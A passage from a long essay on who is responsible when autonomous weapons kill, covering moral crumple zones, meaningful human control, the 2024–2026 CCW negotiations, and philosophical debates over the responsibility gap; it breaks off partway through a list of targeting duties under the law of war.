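In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the shift of blame after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. This can happen without anyone planning it, simply because the operator was there and everyone else was far away.

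One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel had gone out, and the operators took this to mean that the valve was shut, but it meant only that the system had sent the command to shut it. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

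The reactor at Three Mile Island would probably have survived if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone, and early accounts blamed operator error. The presidential commission that investigated traced their mistake to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the industry's failure to pass on the lesson of a similar incident at another plant. The operators had the authority to act and spent hours trying to find out what was wrong, but the control panel didn't show them clearly.

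It is unfair to blame an operator for a mistake that a conscientious person with the same training, screen and time would probably have made. By this test, the Three Mile Island operators should not be blamed, and the Patriot crew probably should not be either. The same applies to an analyst who has twenty seconds to notice that a supposed courier is a delivery driver.

Some operators have control over an automated system and fail to use it. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could see the road and had a brake pedal and full authority to use it. Her job was to watch, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone for much of the trip. A conscientious person in her place would probably have been watching the road. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to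 endangerment and received three years' probation.

Even so, the same investigators criticised Uber heavily. The software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one and had done little to keep a lone driver alert through uneventful hours. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez can deserve her conviction and still be a crumple zone, because holding her fully responsible did not justify excusing Uber.

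The comparison with a stranger in the analyst's chair also overlooks that a conscientious person might have refused the job. If an analyst knows that one name in ten is wrong and that he will have twenty seconds for each, the lack of time excuses his mistake about the driver but not his taking part. How much he is to blame for taking part depends on whether he complained, what would have happened to him if he had refused, and how much he knew. A conscript three weeks into the job is less to blame than a major who helped write the procedure.

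### Tracking and tracing

Having a human operator is therefore not enough for control, and some philosophers think it is not necessary either. The best-known attempt to say what control requires is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018). It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions, in the sense that matters for blame, when the actions come from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. An analyst who would call off the strike if he learned about the flour has this kind of control, while a man acting under hypnosis does not.

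Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from a single mind to a whole system of people, machines and procedures, and gave it two conditions:

1. Tracking: the system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts of the situation. If there is good reason not to strike, the system should not strike.
2. Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, and must also see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

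Besides technical knowledge, tracing thus requires somebody to accept that they will have to answer for the outcome. Neither condition requires a person to approve each target, so the account appeals to people who think a well-designed automatic system can be under better control than a tired analyst.

Tracing is easy in the version of the driver's death where the analyst watched the road for a week and picked the man himself, because the analyst understood what a strike does and knew he would have to answer for it. Tracking is less certain. The flour was a decisive reason not to strike, but it had no influence because nobody called the mill. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, a process can respond to reasons without catching every one, so the analyst may have had enough control. If the army never checked its analysts' suspicions, its procedure would have failed the tracking condition even though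 it used no software.

Whether the ranked list satisfies tracking depends on the review. A proper review might take the flour into account. With a twenty-second review, the strike is based only on routes and phone contacts, and the system would have killed a courier and a baker's driver alike if their records looked the same. Tracing may also fail if the analyst knows nothing about the error rate and the commander who chose the threshold never considers himself responsible for the approvals. If the commander has seen the test results and accepts that he will answer for the approvals, a list reviewed this quickly satisfies tracing but still fails tracking.

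Tracking is hardest in the drone version, because no sensor on the drone can distinguish flour from rifles in the back of a van. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. The officer could make up for this beforehand by choosing a place where the reasons against striking do not arise. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) notes that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. A drone that can attack only warships on an empty stretch of sea tracks the relevant reasons fairly well, but one that attacks vans in a district with a flour mill does not, regardless of who launches it.

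Failing the two conditions does not excuse an officer who knew about the drone's errors when she launched it. The conditions describe the control that someone ought to have over a system, so people who gave up that control cannot use its absence as an excuse.

One objection to the account is that tracking depends on whose reasons count, and the people around a strike disagree. The commander wants couriers dead, the lawyers want the rules kept, and the driver wants to get home. Another is that tracking seems to measure whether a system behaves well rather than whether it obeys. If a drone broke off every attack its commander ordered on a civilian car, its behaviour would fit the relevant moral reasons better than his orders did, but it would be odd to say that he controlled it.

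Some military lawyers would drop the idea of human control. They argue that the degree of human involvement doesn't matter if a weapon attacks only what the law permits, and that human involvement can't make any other attack lawful. They are right that human approval has no value in itself. But someone must judge in advance whether the weapon will behave lawfully at a given place and time, and that person needs the understanding that tracing requires.

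I think the more damaging objection concerns the words "in a position to understand". An army could send a junior officer on a two-day course, have her sign a form accepting responsibility for the drone, and claim to have satisfied the tracing condition. She would still be a moral crumple zone, despite the signed form. To prevent this, the condition has to require real understanding and enough authority to change the system or ground it. With modern machine learning, even the designers may not understand the system well enough, and neither may anyone else. Supporters of the account can answer that such a weapon should not be deployed. That answer is consistent, but few armies are likely to accept it.

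### The words in the weapons talks

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it soon became a common demand in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. US policy, as quoted in Miller's *Command Responsibility* (2021), instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can exercise judgement once, before launch, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still direct the weapon afterwards.

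The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980 whose protocols already deal with mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A Group of Governmental Experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on "elements of an instrument", wording that could later go into a treaty or into something weaker. Its draft of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), combined the two vocabularies: "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was necessary to ensure that the use of these weapons complied with international law. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems.)

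"Context-appropriate" is vague, but the December draft listed measures that would make it more specific. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the length of the mission, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. They should be able to deactivate it in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. Humans should assess the legal obligations. States should also test the weapons realistically, train the people who use them and take steps against automation bias. For the officer with the drone, this would mean allowing something like two attacks on one road within an hour, instead of letting the drone attack anywhere in the district until its fuel runs out.

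According to the draft, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about such weapons, since "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". This rules out blaming the drone for the driver's death, but it does not identify a human to blame. The officer's only decision was about the launch, and if that decision was reasonable, the driver's family has no particular person to hold responsible under the draft's wording.

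The December draft was provisional, and negotiators changed it in the last week of talks. In the machine-made transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), delegates debate whether "human judgement and control" should become "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change. Its delegate argued that the old phrase could easily be read as requiring continuing human control over the weapon, when humans can also exercise judgement through design, mission planning and activation. The United Kingdom agreed, and added that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an attack lawful. Portugal, by contrast, had insisted that control must be inherently human.

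Ireland proposed that people remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the operation. Singapore saw a practical difficulty, because an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene usefully. Bangladesh worried that letting people exercise control "directly or indirectly" could make human involvement remote or merely procedural.

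The ICRC took a position between these. Its delegate said that the law of war does not necessarily require users to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This seems to me the best answer to the air-defence example. The crew of a ship at sea cannot approve each shot, but they can know that anything approaching at that speed is almost certainly a missile, whereas the officer has no comparable knowledge about vans.

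### What survived in September

The Group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it the following week at the preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements define the weapons, require control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, set out measures to reduce risks over a weapon's life, and address responsibility and accountability.

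Shortly before the definition was adopted, according to the United Nations transcript of that session, the chair said that it depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. He also said that the people planning an attack have done the selecting when they pick out a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but that a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon when they give it a category and it determines which objects in that category to engage. By that distinction, an officer who sends a drone to destroy vehicles that move in a certain pattern is using a lethal autonomous weapon.

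Several states complained about what had been cut from the report. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice, and both Panama and Cuba regretted the loss of the ethical considerations. France listed subjects that still needed work, including legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to alter its own mission parameters, both of which the December draft had covered. Brazil objected that the report did not recognise the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which had also been in the December draft.

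Brazil complained that the report had dropped references to reliability, predictability and traceability that were "present in all the previous versions". This complaint is less accurate, because the earlier December draft does not contain those words either.

The loss of traceability matters most for deciding who is answerable. If nobody has to record why the drone identified this van as a match, an inquiry may have nothing to examine. A state could then exercise control and human judgment in every way the report describes and still be unable to tell the family what happened.

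### A treaty or the law as it stands

By August 2026, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. The Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November, instead agreed on a two-year mandate to develop an instrument. The conference president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Şafak reports that the parties settled on "develop". The experts are also to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reported.

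Around 100 countries had backed binding rules within a short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so a few objectors could block the rules.

Supporters of a treaty argue partly that the law would be uncertain without one. At the September meeting, Austria warned that states would otherwise develop many national interpretations and weaken the law they all claim to follow. New Zealand wanted common obligations and standards. Panama's delegate had earlier argued that without human control, it may be impossible to determine who is legally responsible when a weapon's operation leads to a war crime. Stop Killer Robots likewise holds that responsibility is possible only where there is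 meaningful human control. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also warned before the conference that armies would soon come to depend on these weapons, making rules harder to agree on.

Russia maintains that the law of war already applies in full. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, said the weapons could reduce war's harm to civilians, and wanted each state to decide what form human control should take. The American delegate praised the agreed text on control and human judgment, and asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply and for voluntary exchanges about national practice. Türkiye, which also opposes a binding instrument, stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

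Almost no one in Geneva disputes Russia's main premise, that existing law applies, so it does not settle much. That law already requires the drone's attack on the van to respect the distinction between civilians and fighters. It does not specify how large an area the officer may give the drone, for how long, or how many errors in testing are too many. States that agree on the law spent a week disagreeing about what it requires of her. If each state decides for itself, it will tend to allow whatever its weapons can already do.

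But a binding treaty that merely repeated the phrase "control and human judgment" would leave the same questions open. Precise rules would answer more of them. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes the draft elements. It proposes adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule restricting the others to military objectives "by nature". A warship or a missile launcher is a military objective by nature, whereas a van becomes one only through how someone uses it. The rule would have barred the officer from sending the drone after vans, so nobody would need to ask afterwards how much judgement she had exercised.

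Singapore pointed out that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that build and use these weapons. Consensus rules give those states a reason to keep negotiating but little reason to compromise. In *Lowest Common Denominator*, Geith (2026) used a new dataset and text analysis to study the bargaining, and found that several great powers consistently opposed new regulation while weaker states formed coalitions to gain influence. Together, the opposition and the coalitions hindered the gradual exchange of concessions that consensus rules are supposed to encourage.

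Governments can avoid the need for consensus by negotiating outside this convention, as they did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in a committee of the UN General Assembly that called for negotiating an instrument on autonomous weapons. If the experts cannot agree on a binding protocol by the end of 2028, those states will have to choose between waiting for the largest arms producers to agree and writing rules without them.

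## The argument that nobody is responsible

Some philosophers make a stronger claim than Panama's delegate did in Geneva. They say certain machines create a real responsibility gap, so the driver's family could read every file the army owns and still have no one to blame.

### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control. For ordinary machines, he thought, the operating manual settles who has control. The operator can learn from it what the machine will do, and she accepts responsibility for the results when she uses the machine as the manual describes. The manufacturer is responsible if the machine does anything else. For example, someone who burns down her house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

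Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules while it works. Matthias imagined a vehicle on Mars that photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and steers by those records. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth never gave a command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle gathered the misleading records after it landed. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at a financial loss. In a third, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a child while galloping.

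According to Matthias, programmers had been losing control in stages. Someone who writes a program line by line can find every error in it and is responsible for each one. An expert system stores its rules in a form that people can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned as a mass of numbers, so engineers can find out what it will do only by testing it. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error while in use, so mistakes are a normal part of its operation. In genetic programming, one program writes another. Matthias thought society could no longer manage without these machines, so he did not want to ban them. He wanted morality and law to deal with the cases in which nobody has enough control to be responsible.

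His argument is strongest for systems that keep learning after delivery. If a drone stops learning before delivery, the army can test the same program it will later launch, although conditions in the war may differ from those in the tests.

The weakest point is his treatment of statistics. A manufacturer might know, for example, that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. Matthias dismisses this knowledge in a footnote because it is no guarantee against errors. But such knowledge can be enough for responsibility, as it is for an officer who knows how often her drone is wrong. Anyone who knows that three lifts in a hundred perform badly knows enough to decide whether to put one in a hospital. (Matthias grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he calls that a different point.)

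The same difficulty affects Matthias's example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. Matthias says that the programmer cannot justly be held responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. That may be true, but only because the choice was a good one. The programmer controlled which kind of error the program would tend to make, and could explain that choice to a frightened patient.

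### An aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked the same question about war. In his example, a column of enemy soldiers has laid down its weapons and clearly shown that it wants to surrender. An aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs them anyway. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine had full knowledge of the situation and reasons for what it did. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or perhaps it was avenging robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow could find nobody to charge in the pilot's place, and concluded that armies may not use such a weapon. His argument has six steps:

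1. A war can be just only if there is someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills, the candidates are the programmer, the commander who ordered its use and the machine.
3. The programmer is not responsible, because an autonomous system can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. If they warned the army that it might attack the wrong targets, the army took over that risk.
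4. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influence what the machine does without determining it, and it is unfair to blame people for what they cannot control.
5. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility makes sense only where punishment does, and nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
6. So nobody is responsible for these deaths, and it is wrong to use the weapon.

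An army could still insist on blaming the commander. Sparrow thought this would replace one injustice with another, since a court might punish her for something she could not control. He concluded that using the weapon would be unfair either to its victims or to the commander.

Sparrow used "autonomous" in a stronger sense than the negotiators in Geneva do. He had in mind future machines with something like beliefs, desires and values, which they could revise from experience. He wrote that the fire-and-forget weapons of his own time raised no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. The officer's drone, which matches vans to a pattern, seems to belong with those weapons, so on Sparrow's view she is responsible for launching it. Campaigners who use his argument against every autonomous weapon apply it more broadly than he did.

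Sparrow doubted that human approval would solve the problem for long. Battles are speeding up, an enemy can jam the link to the operator, and once one state stops using operators, others will feel pressure to do the same. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may rely on a computer that labels the aircraft around him as friend or foe.

### Does a just war need a culprit for every death?

Sparrow gave several reasons for his first premise. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin. Relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. The rule that soldiers must distinguish between legitimate and illegitimate targets has to apply to somebody. And prosecuting war crimes requires identifying the people behind them. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2019) notes that the concern goes back to Michael Walzer, who thought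 there could be no justice in war "if there are not, ultimately, responsible men and women".

These are good reasons for wanting responsible people in an army, but none of them requires that someone be responsible for every death. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, especially in war, and that sometimes nobody is responsible for them. He objects to a weapon only if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. A weapon might therefore pass his test even if nobody was responsible for one in a thousand of the deaths it caused. To rule it out, he would need to show how often such deaths occur, not just that they can occur.

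His reasons also support different kinds of responsibility. The relatives are entitled to an explanation, which an officer can owe them even if she did nothing wrong. A guilty person is needed only for prosecution, and only if there was a crime.

Sparrow counts anti-personnel mines among the weapons that break his rule, because nobody decides who will step on them. This seems wrong, because people blame whoever lays a mine on the path to a school, even though that person does not know which child will step on it. The mine is objectionable because it kills indiscriminately and the person who laid it knew that it would.

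### The programmer

Sparrow compares programmers to parents, who are no longer responsible for children who have left their care. But programmers, unlike parents, build to an army's specification, test what they build and sell it as a weapon. If the programmers warned the army about a fault, his argument moves responsibility to the army, so someone is still responsible. The programmers may be responsible too if they warned that the aircraft sometimes bombs people who are surrendering and sold it anyway.

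In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Jai Galliott and John Forge (2021) disagree about whether anyone should design such weapons. Forge thinks all weapons research is wrong, while Galliott thinks capable designers should take part and make the weapons better. But both hold designers responsible for some of the results. Galliott argues that designers are not absolved if their weapon runs out of control, because they know that erratic behaviour is possible.

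On Forge's narrower view, a designer is responsible for supplying a means to kill, but for particular killings only if she had reason to believe that her weapon would be used in that conflict. Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898, and German killing squads used it to massacre civilians in the Soviet Union more than forty years later. Forge does not hold Mauser responsible for the massacres. Unlike Mauser, a team that writes targeting software for a war already under way has reason to believe that its work will be used in that war, even if it cannot predict each death.

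### The commander

Sparrow came close to accepting that the commander is responsible. If autonomy only made a weapon hard to predict, he wrote, using it would be like firing long-range artillery, and whoever gives the order to fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. He resisted the comparison because it has an odd implication. Supporters of smart weapons expect them to be more accurate than shells, but on this view greater autonomy would mean less confidence about what they will hit. He concluded that autonomy must also involve a capacity to choose, though he admitted that its nature "must remain somewhat mysterious".

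Michael Robillard argues in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018) that the idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them is incoherent. In his view, if the machine really decides, it is responsible; otherwise its behaviour results from people's decisions, and those people are responsible.

Sparrow gave an example that seems to escape this choice. A child soldier makes real decisions that the adults who send him into battle do not control, but he is too young to bear responsibility for them. Sparrow concluded that when child soldiers kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths.

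It is hard to believe that nobody is responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply with the example of Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in and around northern Uganda and made them fight. Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for what the children did, because they armed the children and led them into situations where unjust killings were likely. Kony wanted such killings, which might distort anyone's judgement of the case, so Simpson and Müller add a second example in which the purpose is innocent. Someone who gives a learner the keys to a car and lets her drive alone is negligent, even if she is nearly competent.

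They accept that there can be a real responsibility gap when children do harm. In 1993, two ten-year-old boys abducted and murdered a British toddler, James Bulger. If the boys' parents could not reasonably have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But an army that launches an autonomous weapon has armed it and sent it out, which no adult did with those boys.

Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what responsibility requires. They list causal involvement, the ability to weigh options and decide, and knowledge of what might happen, but not control over events once they are under way. Their example is a man with epilepsy who goes for a drive, has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk and chose to drive. A commander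 is in the same position because she cannot predict which mistake the weapon will make, but she knows, or should know, that it may kill civilians or destroy their homes.

The epilepsy case counts against the idea that losing control is an excuse, but whether people would blame the driver depends on the size of the risk. If he had skipped his medication, most people would blame him. If he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had cleared him to drive, few would, even though he knew he could have one. Lauwaert and Oimann might call him responsible either way, because by "responsible" they mean a fitting candidate for blame or punishment, whether or not any follows. They also accept that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the harm.

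Himmelreich disputes the premise that the commander has no control. He argues that she controls an outcome if it would follow in all relevantly similar situations if she gave the order, and would not follow if she withheld it. The outcome does not have to match what she ordered, so she can control a result she tried to avoid. He limits the claim to commanders who have a real choice, where launching the weapon creates a risk of harm and leaving it on the ground does not.

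Suppose the drone is so unreliable that on almost any day it would kill some innocent driver. The officer then controls whether an innocent driver dies, even though she does not control which one. But if the drone makes such a mistake once in ten thousand flights, launching it would usually kill nobody innocent. When it does kill an innocent driver, she seems, by Himmelreich's test, to have much less control over that death, though she still controls whether anyone is exposed to the risk.

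Himmelreich reports that Sven Nyholm looks for responsibility in collaborations where some agents act under the supervision and authority of others. A weapon is then a subordinate and the human in charge answers for it, though Nyholm concedes that he has not worked out a full theory. This approach suits a crew that watches an air-defence system and can stop it, but it is less suited to an officer who loses contact with a drone as soon as it is in the air.

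A commander who sends human soldiers cannot foresee which of them might shoot prisoners out of anger or fear. If one does, he is to blame, and she shares the blame only if she ordered it or failed in her duties as his superior. When a machine replaces the soldier, the person who would have deserved most of the blame is gone, but the commander has no less influence than before. Her army can restrict where the machine flies and test it on thousands of simulated surrenders, which it cannot do with a soldier. She is worse off in one respect, because every soldier already knows what a white flag means, while a machine may make mistakes that no soldier would make and that no tester thought to look for.

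### Blaming the machine

Sparrow considered how an army might punish a machine, whether by docking its wages, locking it up, damaging it or destroying it. He argued that none of this would be punishment unless the machine suffered in a way that people found morally compelling, so that they would feel they had seriously wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. A machine that met this condition would be a moral person, and sending it to war to spare human soldiers would be pointless because its death would matter as much as theirs.

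Responsibility seems to depend more on whether the wrongdoer could understand what it was doing and why that was wrong than on whether it can suffer. People blame the dead, who can no longer suffer, and do not blame dogs, which can. An apology alone cannot show this understanding, since chatbots can already produce one on request.

Lauwaert and Oimann think it would be absurd to hold today's machines responsible, but they keep an open mind about future ones. They imagine a scientist who gradually replaces every cell in a person's body with a microchip over a month, and ask whether it is still nonsense to say that a robot might one day feel pain.

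In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that holding others responsible is a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machine. People can respond to a faulty drone by retraining it or taking it out of service. But they also repair or replace faulty brakes, and the family of a driver killed by those brakes would probably not feel that this had called anyone to account. Sparrow's fifth premise therefore still holds for the weapons that armies have now.

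### Tolerable risk

His second premise does not hold because, as Simpson and Müller point out, regulators, senior officers and politicians also help to determine what a weapon does. They borrow a fuller scheme for assigning responsibility from civil engineering. Suppose the authorities require a bridge to carry vehicles of up to five tons. If someone drives a seven-ton truck across it and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because a stronger bridge would have taken money from better uses. Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level.

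For some products, a single failure cannot show whether the product meets its safety standard. Suppose the standard for the malaria drug mefloquine is that no more than one patient in a thousand hallucinates after taking it. One patient's hallucinations cannot show whether the drug meets that standard, because this depends on the rate among everyone who took it. The company may still owe that patient compensation, even if it was right to sell the drug.

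For autonomous weapons, public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only within its limits. If a civilian died because one of them failed to do this, whoever failed would be to blame. But if the level allowed the weapon to attack one civilian for every hundred combatants, and everyone did their job, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death.

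Simpson and Müller think such a standard could be acceptable, provided that enemy civilians face a lower risk of wrongful death than they would from an all-human force and that the risk is as low as the technology allows. The obvious objection is that an army with these weapons protects its own soldiers by shifting danger onto civilians who never agreed to it. They answer by comparing policies for protecting 20 million people who each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death. The first two come from the philosopher James Lenman.

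| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal cut | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal cut | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Larger equal cut | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

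The sacrifice policy saves nine more lives than the equal cut, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be if the government did nothing. Lenman holds that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions for the safety of each person affected, and the sacrifice policy does not do this. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons resemble the unequal cut instead, because one side's soldiers escape the danger completely, the other side's civilians are somewhat safer than before, and nobody is worse off. The larger equal cut would be fairer, but a machine that fights in place of soldiers cannot provide it.

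This works only if the risk falls for each civilian, and the average risk can fall while some people's risk rises. Imagine a district of 100,000 civilians in which human troops would wrongly kill 20 people at random, a risk of 1 in 5,000 for everyone. A drone would wrongly kill only 10, but all of them would be among the 500 people who drive delivery vans. The drone would halve the deaths but raise each van driver's risk to 1 in 50, 100 times the risk from human troops. For the van drivers, that is the sacrifice policy, and by the principle that Simpson and Müller accept, the army could not justify the drone to them. Errors are likely to be concentrated in this way, because a program that mistakes one delivery van for a courier's will tend to mistake others like it.

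### When everyone took care

Simpson and Müller set out to refute Sparrow, but they concede that there is a "blameworthiness gap" when deaths occur even though everyone met the required standard. Defenders of Sparrow can base their strongest argument on this gap.

In another version of the case of the surrendering soldiers, the manufacturer and the regulator had tested the aircraft on every form of surrender they could think of, and it had made fewer mistakes than human pilots. The commander had read the results, used the aircraft only within its limits and had no safer way to stop the enemy's advance. Its cameras clearly recorded the white flags and raised hands. But the program classified the column as a target because of some combination of features that nobody had thought to test, and the aircraft bombed it. A pilot who saw the same things and bombed the column would be a war criminal.

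One response is to call this an accident. The philosopher Huzeyfe Demirtas compares a similar case to a soldier who takes all reasonable precautions, shoots an arrow into a war zone and kills someone. Demirtas argues that she is not responsible for the death, and that neither is a soldier whose AI unexpectedly malfunctions. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that an autonomous machine can also "unexpectedly function". It can kill the wrong people by choosing, as its makers built it to do. He prefers to compare the machine to the cartoon revolver in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who might decide where to go.

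Champagne's revolver example does little to support his argument. If a police officer fired the revolver in a crowded street and a bullet turned aside and killed a passer-by, most people would blame the officer for firing it and the police force for issuing it. Champagne also claims that a truly autonomous robot's actions have no causal link to its makers, so it would not matter whether Disney or the Taliban had built it. That cannot be true of a machine that engineers train, because their choice of training affects the machine's actions even when it does not determine them. Champagne himself says that people can refuse to release such machines, or publicly accept the consequences beforehand.

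Still, the aircraft differs from an arrow or a stray shell in that its program processed the men's flags and raised hands before attacking. We condemn a pilot who does this because he understood that the men were surrendering and killed them anyway. The program did not understand this, so its attack lacks what makes the pilot's a crime, even if the two look alike from the ground. When a bear kills a hiker, the act would also be murder if a human did it, but nobody concludes that a murder has occurred for which no one is responsible.

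But the aircraft differs from the bear in that the army sent it. The army replaced a pilot with a machine, and a pilot could have recognised the surrender and would have had to answer for ignoring it. The change also benefited the army by keeping its pilots out of danger. The army seems to owe the dead soldiers' families an account of what happened and why it accepted the risk, and perhaps compensation, even if nobody in the army deserves blame.

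Sparrow concluded that the army should not have sent the aircraft at all. Suppose that human pilots would attack surrendering soldiers once in 1,000 missions and the machine once in 10,000. Over 100,000 missions, the pilots would make 100 such attacks and the machine 10. Banning the machine would then lead to 90 more attacks on surrendering soldiers, in exchange for having someone to blame for each attack. Few surrendering soldiers would choose that, and it is hard to see how it shows respect for the enemy.

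Sparrow later changed the emphasis of his argument. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argued that the ethical case for letting machines choose targets in certain restricted domains was stronger than critics had usually acknowledged. His remaining objection was mainly that such weapons fail to respect the humanity of the people they kill.

The figures in that comparison are invented, and an army that wants the machine has good reason to produce figures that favour it. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) considers the most pressing ethical risk to be that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for surrendering their own responsibility for judgement. Simpson and Müller's scheme gives some protection against this, because the authorities are to blame if they fail to regulate the weapon, and they cannot wait until soldiers have died to set the level of risk they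 will tolerate.

The delivery driver's death is a poor example of harm despite due care, because the officer sent the drone after vans in a district with a flour mill. Even the commander of the well-tested aircraft can plead due care only for the first column hit. Every copy running the same program may do the same thing in the same conditions, so anyone who launches another before engineers have found the fault knows of a danger that the first commander was unaware of.

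## War crimes, commanders and states

Anyone who launches a weapon after learning of such a fault may be breaking the law as well as deserving blame. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, places duties on the people who plan and order attacks. Some breaches are crimes punishable by imprisonment, and a state can owe compensation for a breach even without a conviction.

Lawyers have recently debated these issues in connection with a missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children, on 28 February 2026, the first day of a joint American and Israeli air campaign. The evidence points to the United States. People approved the target with the help of software, so the strike involved AI-assisted targeting, not an autonomous weapon. But it raised the problem of an army killing civilians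 when apparently nobody in it meant to, and weapons that select their own targets could make this more common.

### What an attacker has to check

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but treats its central targeting rules as binding custom, as Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains in a legal analysis of the Minab strike. An attacker has three main duties:

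1. Distinction: attack only fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that a school or a house is civilian.
2. Proportionality: do not attack if the incidental harm to civilians is likely to be excessive compared with the military advantage.
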